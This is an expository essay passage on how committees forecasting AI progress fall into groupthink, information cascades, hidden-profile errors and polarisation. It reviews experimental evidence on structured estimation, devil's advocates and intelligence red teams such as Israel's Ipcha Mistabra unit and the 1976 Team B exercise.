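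A later study makes the link more credible. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, after the last of the 19 crises, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to judge the outcomes. They also found that how a group was organised and handled information was related to how well its decisions turned out. Stress and shortage of time made very little difference. Since they also worked from written case histories, their study doesn't rule out hindsight bias, and neither study can prove that faulty procedure caused the failures.

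Janis's account of the causes has less support. He thought cohesion mattered most, but *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies along with the historical research and found little evidence for this. In some experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. The leader's conduct had a more consistent effect. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts, proposed fewer solutions, and tended to go along with a preference the leader stated early.

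Evidence from historical cases is similar. In 1992 the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and several colleagues studied ten decisions. For each, they sorted a fixed set of descriptive statements by how well they fitted historians' accounts, then compared the results with model profiles of good and bad group processes. According to Esser, they agreed with Janis about which of his seven original cases showed groupthink. But they estimated that faults of organisation and procedure contributed strongly to it, while cohesion and outside pressure contributed weakly.

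Ten cases are very few for this causal estimate. But the missile crisis is simpler evidence for it, because by Janis's own account Kennedy's group had essentially the same members as before the Bay of Pigs. Cohesion can hardly explain why they did better the second time, but the changes Kennedy had made to how they worked could.

The psychologist Clark McCauley, whose work Esser also reviews, sees groupthink even in the missile crisis, in the group's quick agreement that it needed a tough military response. The group deliberated carefully only afterwards, about what form the response should take. A committee on AI could likewise agree in ten minutes that AGI is near and then debate the details of a licensing scheme for months, or agree just as quickly that AGI is a fantasy and then debate a small training budget.

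Nobody has found strong support for Janis's whole theory, in which certain conditions produce the symptoms of groupthink and those symptoms lead to bad decisions. In the most ambitious experiment that Rose describes, 64 teams of four worked through a 50-minute exercise, and the results supported only two of the theory's 23 predictions. The teams were newly formed and had nothing at stake, so the results may be a poor guide to how a cabinet behaves.

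The psychologist Robert Baron argued from such results in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that Janis had described the symptoms of groupthink well but was wrong to confine them to cohesive groups under pressure. In his view, self-censorship and a false sense of unanimity arise in ordinary groups when members identify with the group, know which view it favours and doubt their own judgement. An AI advisory body could easily meet those conditions if it has a few engineers and many officials who feel unqualified to contradict them.

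If Baron is right, the symptoms don't show that a committee decided badly, because committees that decide well have them too. The best-supported parts of Janis's theory concern procedure. Decisions tend to be worse when the leader promotes an answer and the group has no method for comparing options or gathering information. An auditor can check all of this from documents, and should not judge a committee's risk by whether its members like each other.

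### Following the first speakers

A committee can go wrong even when its members reason well and feel no loyalty to one another. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people follow earlier speakers and stop revealing what they know themselves.

Suppose a chair asks 15 members in turn whether AI will pass a certain test by 2030. Before anyone looks at the evidence, yes and no are equally likely. Each member has studied different evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. Members hear each other's answers but not the evidence behind them. If what a member infers from the earlier answers and their own evidence balance out, they go by their own evidence.

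Suppose the first member says yes. If the second member's evidence also points to yes, they say yes too. If it points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second member goes by their own and says no. Either way, both members have revealed their evidence. If both said yes, the third member says yes as well, because even if their own evidence points to no, it is outweighed two to one. The fourth member learns nothing from the third, who would have said yes in any case, so they face the same choice and also say yes. The cascade has started, and the remaining members never reveal their evidence.

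The first two members are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they disagree, the evidence is tied, and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so it is wrong one time in five. The chance that a cascade has started is 56% after two speakers and 80% after four.

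A secret vote would use everyone's evidence. The majority is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 members are wrong, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(15, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(15 − k), summed from k = 8 to 15,

or about 8.8%. By speaking in turn, the committee more than doubles its risk of error without anyone behaving foolishly.

The cascade also makes the committee look far more certain than it should be. If 15 members with independent evidence all said yes, the odds in favour of yes would be 32,768 to 1. If the last 13 were following the first two, the odds are only 4 to 1. A newcomer whose evidence is right nine times in ten would have good reason to overrule the 15, since odds of 9 to 1 outweigh odds of 4 to 1. But the newcomer would need to know how the agreement had come about.

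Real people follow each other less readily than this. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), students took turns guessing which of two urns balls were being drawn from, and cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses gave one urn a clear lead. But *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that people put more weight on their own information than the theory predicts. Committee members can also explain their reasons, which gives later speakers some evidence to weigh.

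The danger is therefore greatest when members give conclusions without reasons. In minutes, a cascade would look like several speakers in a row who agree with an earlier one and add nothing. If members sent in written views before the meeting, an auditor can compare them with what each member said aloud. Late speakers who switched to the first two speakers' side without mentioning any new fact probably took part in a cascade.

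### Facts that only one member knows

A secret vote prevents a cascade, but it can't help when every member's own evidence points the wrong way. Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which the right answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, give an example with three judges and two candidates. Here are their numbers, recast as a choice between two policies in which every fact counts equally:

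| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members know | 3 against | 3 for |
| Further facts that each member alone knows | 2 for | 2 against |
| Total that each member can see | 2 for, 3 against | 3 for, 2 against |
| Total that the committee knows | 6 for, 3 against | 3 for, 6 against |

Each of the three members knows three facts in favour of B and two in favour of A, so they all prefer B and would vote for it in an open or secret ballot. Yet A is clearly better. They can discover this only by telling each other what they know, and they have little reason to do so because they already agree.

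Discussion often fails to bring out the facts, partly because a fact is less likely to come up when fewer members know it. Suppose each member of a three-person committee has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), because it goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out. Another reason, according to Fiedler and colleagues, is that people find it rewarding to mention what others already know.

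In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of such tasks. Groups mentioned much more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information, and they decided better when they brought out more of what individual members knew. Groups can still succeed at these tasks. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) asked groups of three to six people to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly.

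Repetition can mislead people even when they have all the facts. Fiedler and colleagues played 84 people a recording in which three flatmates described four applicants for a room. Listeners worked alone, so group pressure could not affect them. When each fact came up once, listeners gave a weaker applicant an average of 46 points out of 100 and a stronger one 60. When the flatmates repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the stronger one's bad points, the scores became 56 and 55. Listeners who had been warned to ignore repetition favoured the weaker applicant even more, by 60 to 55. In a second experiment the stronger applicant kept the lead, though the weaker one again gained from the repetition. A committee that hears METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress from three witnesses may similarly give it too much weight, even if members know it is the same estimate.

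The experimenters set these traps deliberately, and nobody knows how often real committees face them. They seem likely in AI policy, because different people know about capability, diffusion and impact. An engineer may know how a new model performs on a company's private tests, a hospital manager may know why staff didn't use the last system, and a labour economist may know which jobs employers have stopped filling, while all three have read the same headlines. An auditor can list the facts that appear in only one member's written submission and count how many came up in the meeting. If almost none did, the committee mostly discussed information its members already shared.

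### Talking each other into stronger views

In group polarisation, discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe a clear case in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Views within each group also became more alike.

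Psychologists usually explain this in two ways. Members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, including some that are new to them. People also like to hold the approved view at least as firmly as their colleagues do. A committee that starts with an average probability of 65% for AGI by 2040 might therefore finish at 80%, and one that starts at 15% might finish at 5%.

A committee is sometimes right to settle on a probability more extreme than nearly all its members started with. Suppose two members both begin at even odds, and each reaches 70% after studying evidence the other has not seen. Each now has odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the two gives 49 to 9, or 84%. If they read the same report, they have nothing to add to each other's evidence and should stay at 70%. An auditor who sees such a shift should therefore ask what new evidence the members gave one another.

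### Keeping quiet to protect a career

Some people appear to agree without having changed their minds. Janis thought that members of a group caught in groupthink mostly came to believe its view. But Esser reports McCauley's finding that in two of the main cases, before the Bay of Pigs and during the escalation in Vietnam, some advisers went along in public without being persuaded. People can comply in this way without being threatened. In the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran, the political scientist Paul 't Hart concluded that members of the group had complied with what they thought President Reagan wanted.

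Ordinary workplaces have the same problem. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and most had at some time kept a concern about work from their bosses, often because they feared that others would think badly of them.

Which view of AI is unpopular depends on the employer and the year. In 2023 the scientists who signed the extinction statement complained that it was hard to voice their worries. An official whose minister has budgeted heavily for AGI arriving early has a reason to hide doubts about it, and an economist in a department that regards AGI as hype has a reason to hide that they give it a 30% chance by 2035. Their silence will not show in the minutes, which makes this cause harder to detect than the others. The best available evidence is an anonymous poll. If nine of ten members endorse a forecast aloud but only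 five do so anonymously on the same day, some of them are probably afraid to disagree openly, and the auditor should find out who decides their contracts, grants and promotions.

### What to look for in minutes and drafts

Fast agreement alone does not show that a committee agreed too early. In the experiment by Sharika and colleagues, groups that chose the right candidate talked for a median of about nine minutes, and groups that chose the wrong one talked for about eight. The experiment had too few groups to establish or rule out a link between the length of a discussion and its result.

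Strong evidence also produces fast agreement. If five people each have independent evidence that is right 95% of the time, there is a 77% chance that they all agree before they talk. If their evidence is right only two times in three, the chance falls to 14%. So quick unanimity should worry an auditor mainly when the question is hard. Committee members who agree in five minutes that AI agents can break into a company's systems may just have read about the incident at Hugging Face. If they agree as quickly on whether AI will transform the economy by 2040, a question on which informed people differ widely, the auditor should ask what convinced them.

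The following signs apply equally to committees that expect a great deal from AI and those that expect little. Each could have an innocent explanation, which the auditor should check before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign in the minutes or drafts | Likely cause | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chair or minister gives a view of AI's prospects before the members do | Directive leadership | Members had already sent in written forecasts |
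| The papers discuss one option, or give no reason for dropping the others | Poor procedure | An earlier paper compared the options |
| An objection appears in an email or a comment on a draft, but not in the minutes | Self-censorship or a mindguard | The objector withdrew it after getting an answer |
| Speakers endorse earlier speakers and add no evidence | Information cascade | All of them had set out their evidence in writing |
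| Members' submissions contain relevant facts that nobody raised in discussion | Hidden profile | The final report takes the facts into account |
| Several citations lead back to one estimate | Repetition | The committee counted the estimate once |
| The final probability is more extreme than nearly all the members' first ones | Polarisation | Members pooled separate evidence |
| Anonymous answers differ from what members say under their own names | Fear for careers | Members learned something between the two |
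| "May" becomes "will", or "uncertain" becomes "unlikely", with no new source | Any of the above | An editor corrected the wording to match the evidence |

Drafts are especially useful for detecting the last sign, because an auditor can date each change of wording and ask who made it. The public version of the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons, for instance, left out many of the caveats in the classified version.

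An auditor who looks only for signs of groupthink will find some in almost any committee. Esser and a colleague looked for evidence both for and against it in the official inquiry's report on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. By Esser's account, about twice as many of the 88 statements they scored pointed towards groupthink as away from it, and the proportion pointing towards it rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. An auditor can also count evidence on both sides in an AI committee's papers, crediting the committee for each recorded objection, rejected option and change of mind, and can compare the result with the same committee's work on a less contentious subject.

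Most of the groupthink symptoms still won't appear in documents, because they are private beliefs or things people do out of sight. Esser recommends asking members about their own conduct rather than their colleagues', since a member can't see whether someone else is holding back. The auditor should interview members separately and ask each one what they left unsaid, and why. Unanimity is the exception, and for that the auditor should ask each member how many of the others they believe agreed with the decision. If most members had private doubts but each thought everyone else was sure, the committee never had the consensus it reported.

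## Bringing real disagreement into the first discussion

A committee can guard against several of these failures by collecting its members' views before they hear each other's, because discussion seldom overturns the majority's initial view. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that the majority's position on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. Many of those majorities were probably right, but a committee can't rely on discussion to correct a majority that starts out wrong.

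A first meeting on AI timelines could go like this:

1. Before the meeting, each member privately writes down a probability for the same precisely worded question, with the main reasons for it.
2. The secretary shows the committee every estimate and its reasons, without names.
3. Members discuss the widest gaps first and try to find out what people on each side know or assume that the others don't.
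4. The chair asks questions but gives no opinion until everyone else has spoken.
5. Each member privately writes a second estimate and says what changed it, if anything did. The secretary keeps both sets.

The closest test of this sequence comes from Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. They asked students 16 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some students worked alone and answered each question twice, and their second answers were no better on any question. Others answered privately, saw the estimates of the eight to ten people in their group, discussed them online for 90 seconds, then answered privately again. Their second answers were more accurate on three-quarters of the questions. On most questions, the student who had started closest to the truth changed their answer least, as they should have.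 Still, a group's combined second estimate was usually worse than its best member's first one, so the groups did not use everything their members knew.

### Why it helps to disagree even when everyone is wrong

The best evidence for seeking out disagreement comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). In the study, 135 groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, the researchers divided the facts so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest to each member, an arrangement called a hidden profile. Each student read their facts and named a favourite in private, and the researchers formed the groups based on those choices.

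| Members' favourites before discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The second row matters most because it shows that disagreement helped even when everyone started with a wrong answer. No member could have won the others over to the right answer from the start, yet these groups found it more than three times as often as the groups that agreed.

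Disagreement helped mainly by making people talk more. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed mentioned no facts at all, because its members told each other their preferences and stopped. Members who disagreed also focused less on facts that everyone knew or that suited their own favourite, though this mattered less. Both effects led them to discuss the best candidate more, and once the researchers accounted for that, little of the difference in success between the two kinds of group remained.

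About three-quarters of the groups in the second row still chose badly, and the difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). An earlier experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In that experiment, 12% of the groups meant to disagree succeeded, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that at most 15 of its 57 groups held the intended mix of opinions. This is a reasonable defence, but the evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong still comes largely from one experiment.

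Groups that split two against one did as well as groups in which all three members disagreed, so a chair may need only one person who really holds another view. That person doesn't have to be right. A member who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2080 may both be badly wrong about the date, but while arguing they may bring up what a hospital learned from its last AI system or how a laboratory's newest model performed.

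### Real dissenters and assigned critics

When everyone agrees, a chair may appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured view, whatever that person believes. This appeals to groups because, as Nemeth writes in *How to make the best decisions* (2018), a book extract published by Spirituality & Health, they want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

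*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared authentic dissent with a devil's advocate and with no dissent. People who faced a real dissenter had a larger share of original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and changed their own attitudes more. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for what they already believed, so appointing one could leave a committee more attached to its first answer.

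In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that authentic dissenters led people to more and better solutions than assigned devil's advocates did. This held whether people knew that the advocate believed the assigned case, knew that the advocate didn't, or knew nothing either way. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, though that explanation fits less well when the advocate is sincere.

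For a third experiment, reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at whether the groups sought information that favoured the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did, partly because it affected how confident the members were.

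Assigned critics can still help. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk combined the earlier research in 1990 and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that the role can help even where people already disagree. Their groups divided money between two options over several decisions, and the tendency to stick with a losing course fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

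These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things. Schwenk found that an assigned critic is usually better than none. Nemeth mostly compared assigned critics with real ones, and found the assigned critics less effective. The finding that a devil's advocate can entrench the first view does count against Schwenk's conclusion, but it is about what people thought, whereas Schwenk's conclusion is about how well they judged.

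A chair should look for a real dissenter first, and members' private estimates are the easiest way to find one. If all nine members put the probability of AGI before 2035 at 80% or more, the chair can invite a well-informed outsider who puts it at 20%, and if they all say 5%, someone who says 60%. If nobody suitable is available, members can write the opposing case themselves. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing pages on why a decision they have just made is wrong, then answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, but offers no measurements.

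Officials who use AI models to stand in for missing dissenters should at least choose models from different companies. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss four kinds of question, including who would win matches at the 2026 World Cup. The answers the models agreed on were more accurate than the average of their separate answers. Discussion did not improve accuracy in groups made up of copies of one model, which the researchers tested on two of the four tasks. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) also found no benefit from discussion among three copies of one model on forecasting questions. Asking one chatbot to imitate nine experts is therefore a poor substitute for consulting nine experts. Neither study tested whether AI critics improve a human committee.

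### When talk improves an estimate and when it harms it

Merely seeing other people's answers can make a group look surer than it should. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times without speaking. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everybody's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

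When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an official who relied on that range would have been more easily misled after the exchange than before. This happened more when students saw only the average, which is a good reason for the secretary to display every estimate.

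Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a different measure of accuracy and different statistical tests, and concluded that seeing other answers had helped. Both conclusions may be right, because individuals can improve while their average does not. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that makes this clear:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

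The left side is the group's error. The first term on the right is the typical member's error, and the variance measures how far the members' forecasts are from their average. If everyone moves towards that average and it stays where it is, both of these terms fall by the same amount. The members are then closer to the truth on average, but the group's error is unchanged.

A group's average estimate improves only if the more accurate members have more influence. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker and colleagues let people see only each other's numerical estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the groups tended to move towards their more accurate members, because those members revised their answers less. When everyone saw one central person's answer, the groups moved towards that answer, whether or not doing so brought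 them closer to the truth.

An ordinary conversation can work like the second arrangement. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into 200 groups of 20. Half the groups chatted online for three minutes and half exchanged only numbers. Chatting improved the group's average in 69% of groups where most members' first estimates were on the same side of that average as the truth, but in only 40% of groups where most were on the other side. The effect of exchanging numbers depended much less on where people started, but it improved the average in only 45% of groups overall, no better than chance.

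Groups that chatted also did better when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the true answer. But talkative people were hardly any more accurate than quiet ones. These results only indirectly support having the chair speak last, because the experiment had no chairs. The laboratory studies of directive leaders in Esser's review support it more directly.

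Equal influence isn't always best, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found no pattern of influence that suited every question. When a few wild guesses distort the average, a group may do better if one ordinary member has more influence than the others. The students in Zurich made many wild guesses, and their plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer only 21% of the time.

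A committee can limit the effect of wild guesses by using the median forecast instead of the average. It can also ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2035, instead of asking for a year. One member who answers "2300" will make the average year decades later, but the same member can't give a probability below zero, which limits how far they can shift the average probability.

### What this implies for Delphi

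The Delphi method gives structure to the same process. Experts answer anonymously, a moderator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they revise their own, usually over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review that found Delphi groups usually made better estimates than separate individuals or ordinary discussion groups. The later experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that sharing numbers alone may not produce this benefit, so a Delphi moderator should circulate the experts' reasons too. Gürçay and colleagues also mention a 1974 experiment in which groups that received both reasons and statistics were more accurate than those that received only statistics.

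The usual stopping rule is more of a problem. In the original Delphi procedure, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, the rounds continue until the experts reach consensus. That makes agreement the goal, and experts can reach it by giving in without being persuaded. For AI timelines, it is better to stop after two rounds unless someone brings new evidence, and to publish the remaining disagreement.

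Anonymity also prevents the committee from questioning a dissenter, such as the only member who expects rapid progress, even when it has that person's reasons. A reasonable compromise is to show the estimates without names and let members identify themselves in the discussion. Nobody should have to, because some may have kept quiet earlier to protect their careers.

A big panel can also split into small groups. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas cite several experiments in which averaging the answers that small groups agreed on was more accurate than averaging many independent answers. The UN panel's 40 members could discuss a question in eight groups of five and then compare the results. Members' first private estimates would still be worth keeping, in case a group just followed its loudest member.

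### A nine-person example

Suppose nine advisers estimate the chance that an AI system will pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI, including its cost limit, by the end of 2035. The numbers here are invented.

| Member | First estimate | Second estimate | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | Nothing |
| B | 10% | 20% | Newer results on long projects |
| C | 15% | 25% | Newer results on long projects |
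| D | 20% | 30% | Newer results on long projects |
| E | 25% | 25% | Nothing |
| F | 30% | 35% | Newer results on long projects |
| G | 60% | 45% | The cost limit |
| H | 70% | 50% | The cost limit |
| I | 80% | 80% | Nothing |
| Average | 35% | 35% | |
| Median | 25% | 30% | |

The chair starts with the widest gap in the first estimates, between F's 30% and G's 60%, and splits the question in two. How likely is it that AI will be able to do the work at any price? If it can, how likely is it that a company will sell it cheaply enough by the deadline? Some evidence supports this approach. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026), groups told to break estimation problems into parts were more accurate than groups told to combine their first guesses.

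G now realises that 60% answered only the first part of the question. G gives the second part a 75% chance, which lowers the estimate to 45% (0.60 × 0.75). H had made the same mistake. B, C, D and F, whose estimates were low, had all relied on tests of older models, which often failed at long projects. Participant I, an engineer, describes newer results, and all four raise their estimates.

The average hasn't moved, but the committee now knows that its forecast depends on prices as well as capability, and that four members had been using old evidence. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, has fallen from 26 points to 20. By the identity above, the members' average squared error will be about 0.027 lower whether or not AI passes the test, but the error of the committee's average will be the same as before.

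Now suppose the same second estimates came back with the last column blank, or with comments such as "closer to the group". A member may sensibly move towards well-informed colleagues, but the committee then has no more evidence than it started with. The record could read:

"Before discussion, members' estimates ranged from 5% to 80%, with a median of 25%. Six members then moved towards the average without giving a new reason. The committee is keeping the first estimates as its forecast and is no more confident than before."

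The chair should also ask those six privately why they moved. Some may have heard a good argument and not written it down, in which case the secretary can add it to the record. Others may have moved because they wanted to finish the meeting.

The example also shows what a dominant speaker could do. Becker and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula:

new average = C × H + (1 − C) × L

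H is the influential member's estimate, L is the average of everyone else's, and C is the influential member's share of the total influence. If all nine members have equal influence, C is one-ninth. If member I dominated the meeting with a one-third share, the average would become 80%/3 + 29.4% × 2/3, or about 46%. If member B did, it would fall to about 29%. Six of the nine members' initial estimates were below the average, so if each member were equally likely to dominate, the average would fall two times out of three, regardless of how likely AGI is.

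### Time, conflict and attention-seekers

Discussing real disagreement takes time. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer than groups that agreed. A committee must also allow time for two rounds of writing, so it should probably use the full procedure only for the few questions whose answers could change a decision. A committee choosing between two licensing schemes might need it to forecast when AGI will arrive, but not to count the data centres under construction, which an official can look up.

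Disagreement also causes friction, and members may come to dislike someone who keeps objecting. The chair can reduce this by asking about the estimate instead of the person. If a member estimates 80%, "What would have to be true for 80% to be right?" is easier to answer calmly than "Why do you think that?" It also lets members who hold a different view help explain the estimate.

Some people dissent for attention. Lorenz and colleagues removed four answers as "fun moves", in which students entered absurdly high figures to see how far they could shift the group's average or to make steep lines on its chart. An adviser who enjoys being the committee's prophet or cynic could do the same less obviously. Raising the first estimate from 80% to 100% would increase the committee's average by about two points but leave its median at 25%. Asking for reasons also helps, because others can check them.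 A chair should be slow to accuse anyone, since a sincere dissenter can look just like an attention-seeker. Companies and campaigners may also raise doubts to delay a decision, and checking their evidence works better than guessing at their motives.

### From the laboratory to a standing committee

The students who chose a pilot knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each student had facts the others lacked. Nobody can give an AI committee the same assurances, and its members will wait years to learn whether they were right. Some of the facts they need don't exist yet. Most of the estimation experiments used questions with known answers, so they are better evidence of how opinions spread through a group than of how well a group can forecast AI.

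The groups were also temporary. Becker and colleagues warn that their participants were anonymous strangers, and that status and group norms may have more influence in real organisations. If so, it is even more important for a minister or a famous scientist to speak late. The participants in the study of employees and managers were more like members of a real committee, but they too met in groups of three formed for the experiment.

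Members of a standing committee soon learn each other's views. By the third meeting everyone may know who wrote an 80% estimate, so leaving names off no longer protects anyone, and the others may have learned to ignore a lone dissenter. The chair can bring in guests with different views, replace some members each year, or ask for estimates on new questions where nobody has a settled position.

A committee can also test whether this procedure works by including a few questions that will have answers within a year, then comparing the accuracy of its first and second estimates. If the first estimates are regularly more accurate, the discussions are making the estimates worse and the chair should run them differently.

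## Setting up a red team that is heard

A red team is a unit whose job is to challenge an organisation's assumptions, plans or estimates. Its members have paid time and a boss outside the group they criticise, so they can trace a forecast back to its sources, redo a calculation or interview an engineer whom the group didn't invite. By contrast, a committee member who forecasts 80% when everyone else forecasts 25% usually has another job, reads the same papers as the others and needs their goodwill at the next meeting.

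Red teams are still assigned critics, though, and in laboratory studies assigned critics do less good than people who really disagree. A red team therefore needs members with real doubts, and they must be free to report that they found nothing wrong. That freedom also makes their objections more informative. Suppose 30% of a committee's forecasts have a serious flaw. If the red team objects to 95% of the flawed forecasts and 90% of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 31%. If it objects to 70% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones, the chance rises to 60%.

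Whoever sets up a red team has to decide who appoints its members, whom they report to, what they may read, whether they criticise the existing estimate or write a rival one, and whether leaders must answer them in writing. Governments have tried several combinations.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not attack until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. On the recommendation of the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, the army set up a unit to argue against its own assessments, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is more likely" in Aramaic. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, wrote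 in 2007 that the unit's officers were experienced and respected, and that their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all major decision-makers.

The unit's head used that access in September 2023, warning four times in three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to every senior decision-maker in the army and the government. The Cipher Brief reports that the unit had by then shrunk to a handful of staff. The warnings did not change the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred, and on 7 October Hamas attacked and killed about 1,200 people.

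The unit warned of a confrontation, which is much less specific than a warning of a mass invasion. The army's own investigators concluded that the main failure was that nobody at any level had considered an invasion, The Jerusalem Post reported. They also found that Hamas had come close to invading three times in 2022 and 2023. Israeli intelligence learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners, so a red team with access to all its files before the attack would not have found it either.

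A junior analyst known as V, a sergeant in signals intelligence, gave a more specific warning. Shortly before the attack, V emailed senior officers that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to a paper from IDA, a research institute that works for the US government. A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." A red team should therefore be able to take evidence from junior staff and pass it upwards.

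Knowing the history did not help. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) reports that two weeks before the attack, the commander of the same signals unit sent staff a letter warning that the error of 1973 could recur. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Stein, 2024) argues that psychological and organisational explanations overlook politicians, whose worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. If so, no red team design can make a minister listen, but a duty to answer in writing can make the minister give a reason that others can check. In September 2023, such an answer would have had to set out the evidence that Hamas was still deterred.

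### Team B

Team B, by contrast, got a hearing but was wrong. The CIA had underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s critics said it was still playing down the threat. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to an experiment that the president's intelligence advisory board wanted. Outsiders, called Team B, would read the same secret evidence as the government's analysts, Team A, and write rival estimates.

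Two groups of outsiders studied technical questions: the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet low-altitude air defences. A third group, usually called Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Team B acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

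Pipes's group accused the agencies of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. The criticism was reasonable, but the group's own forecasts were poor. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235. It also reasoned in a way that never let a lack of evidence count against the threat. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed a system for doing so anyway.

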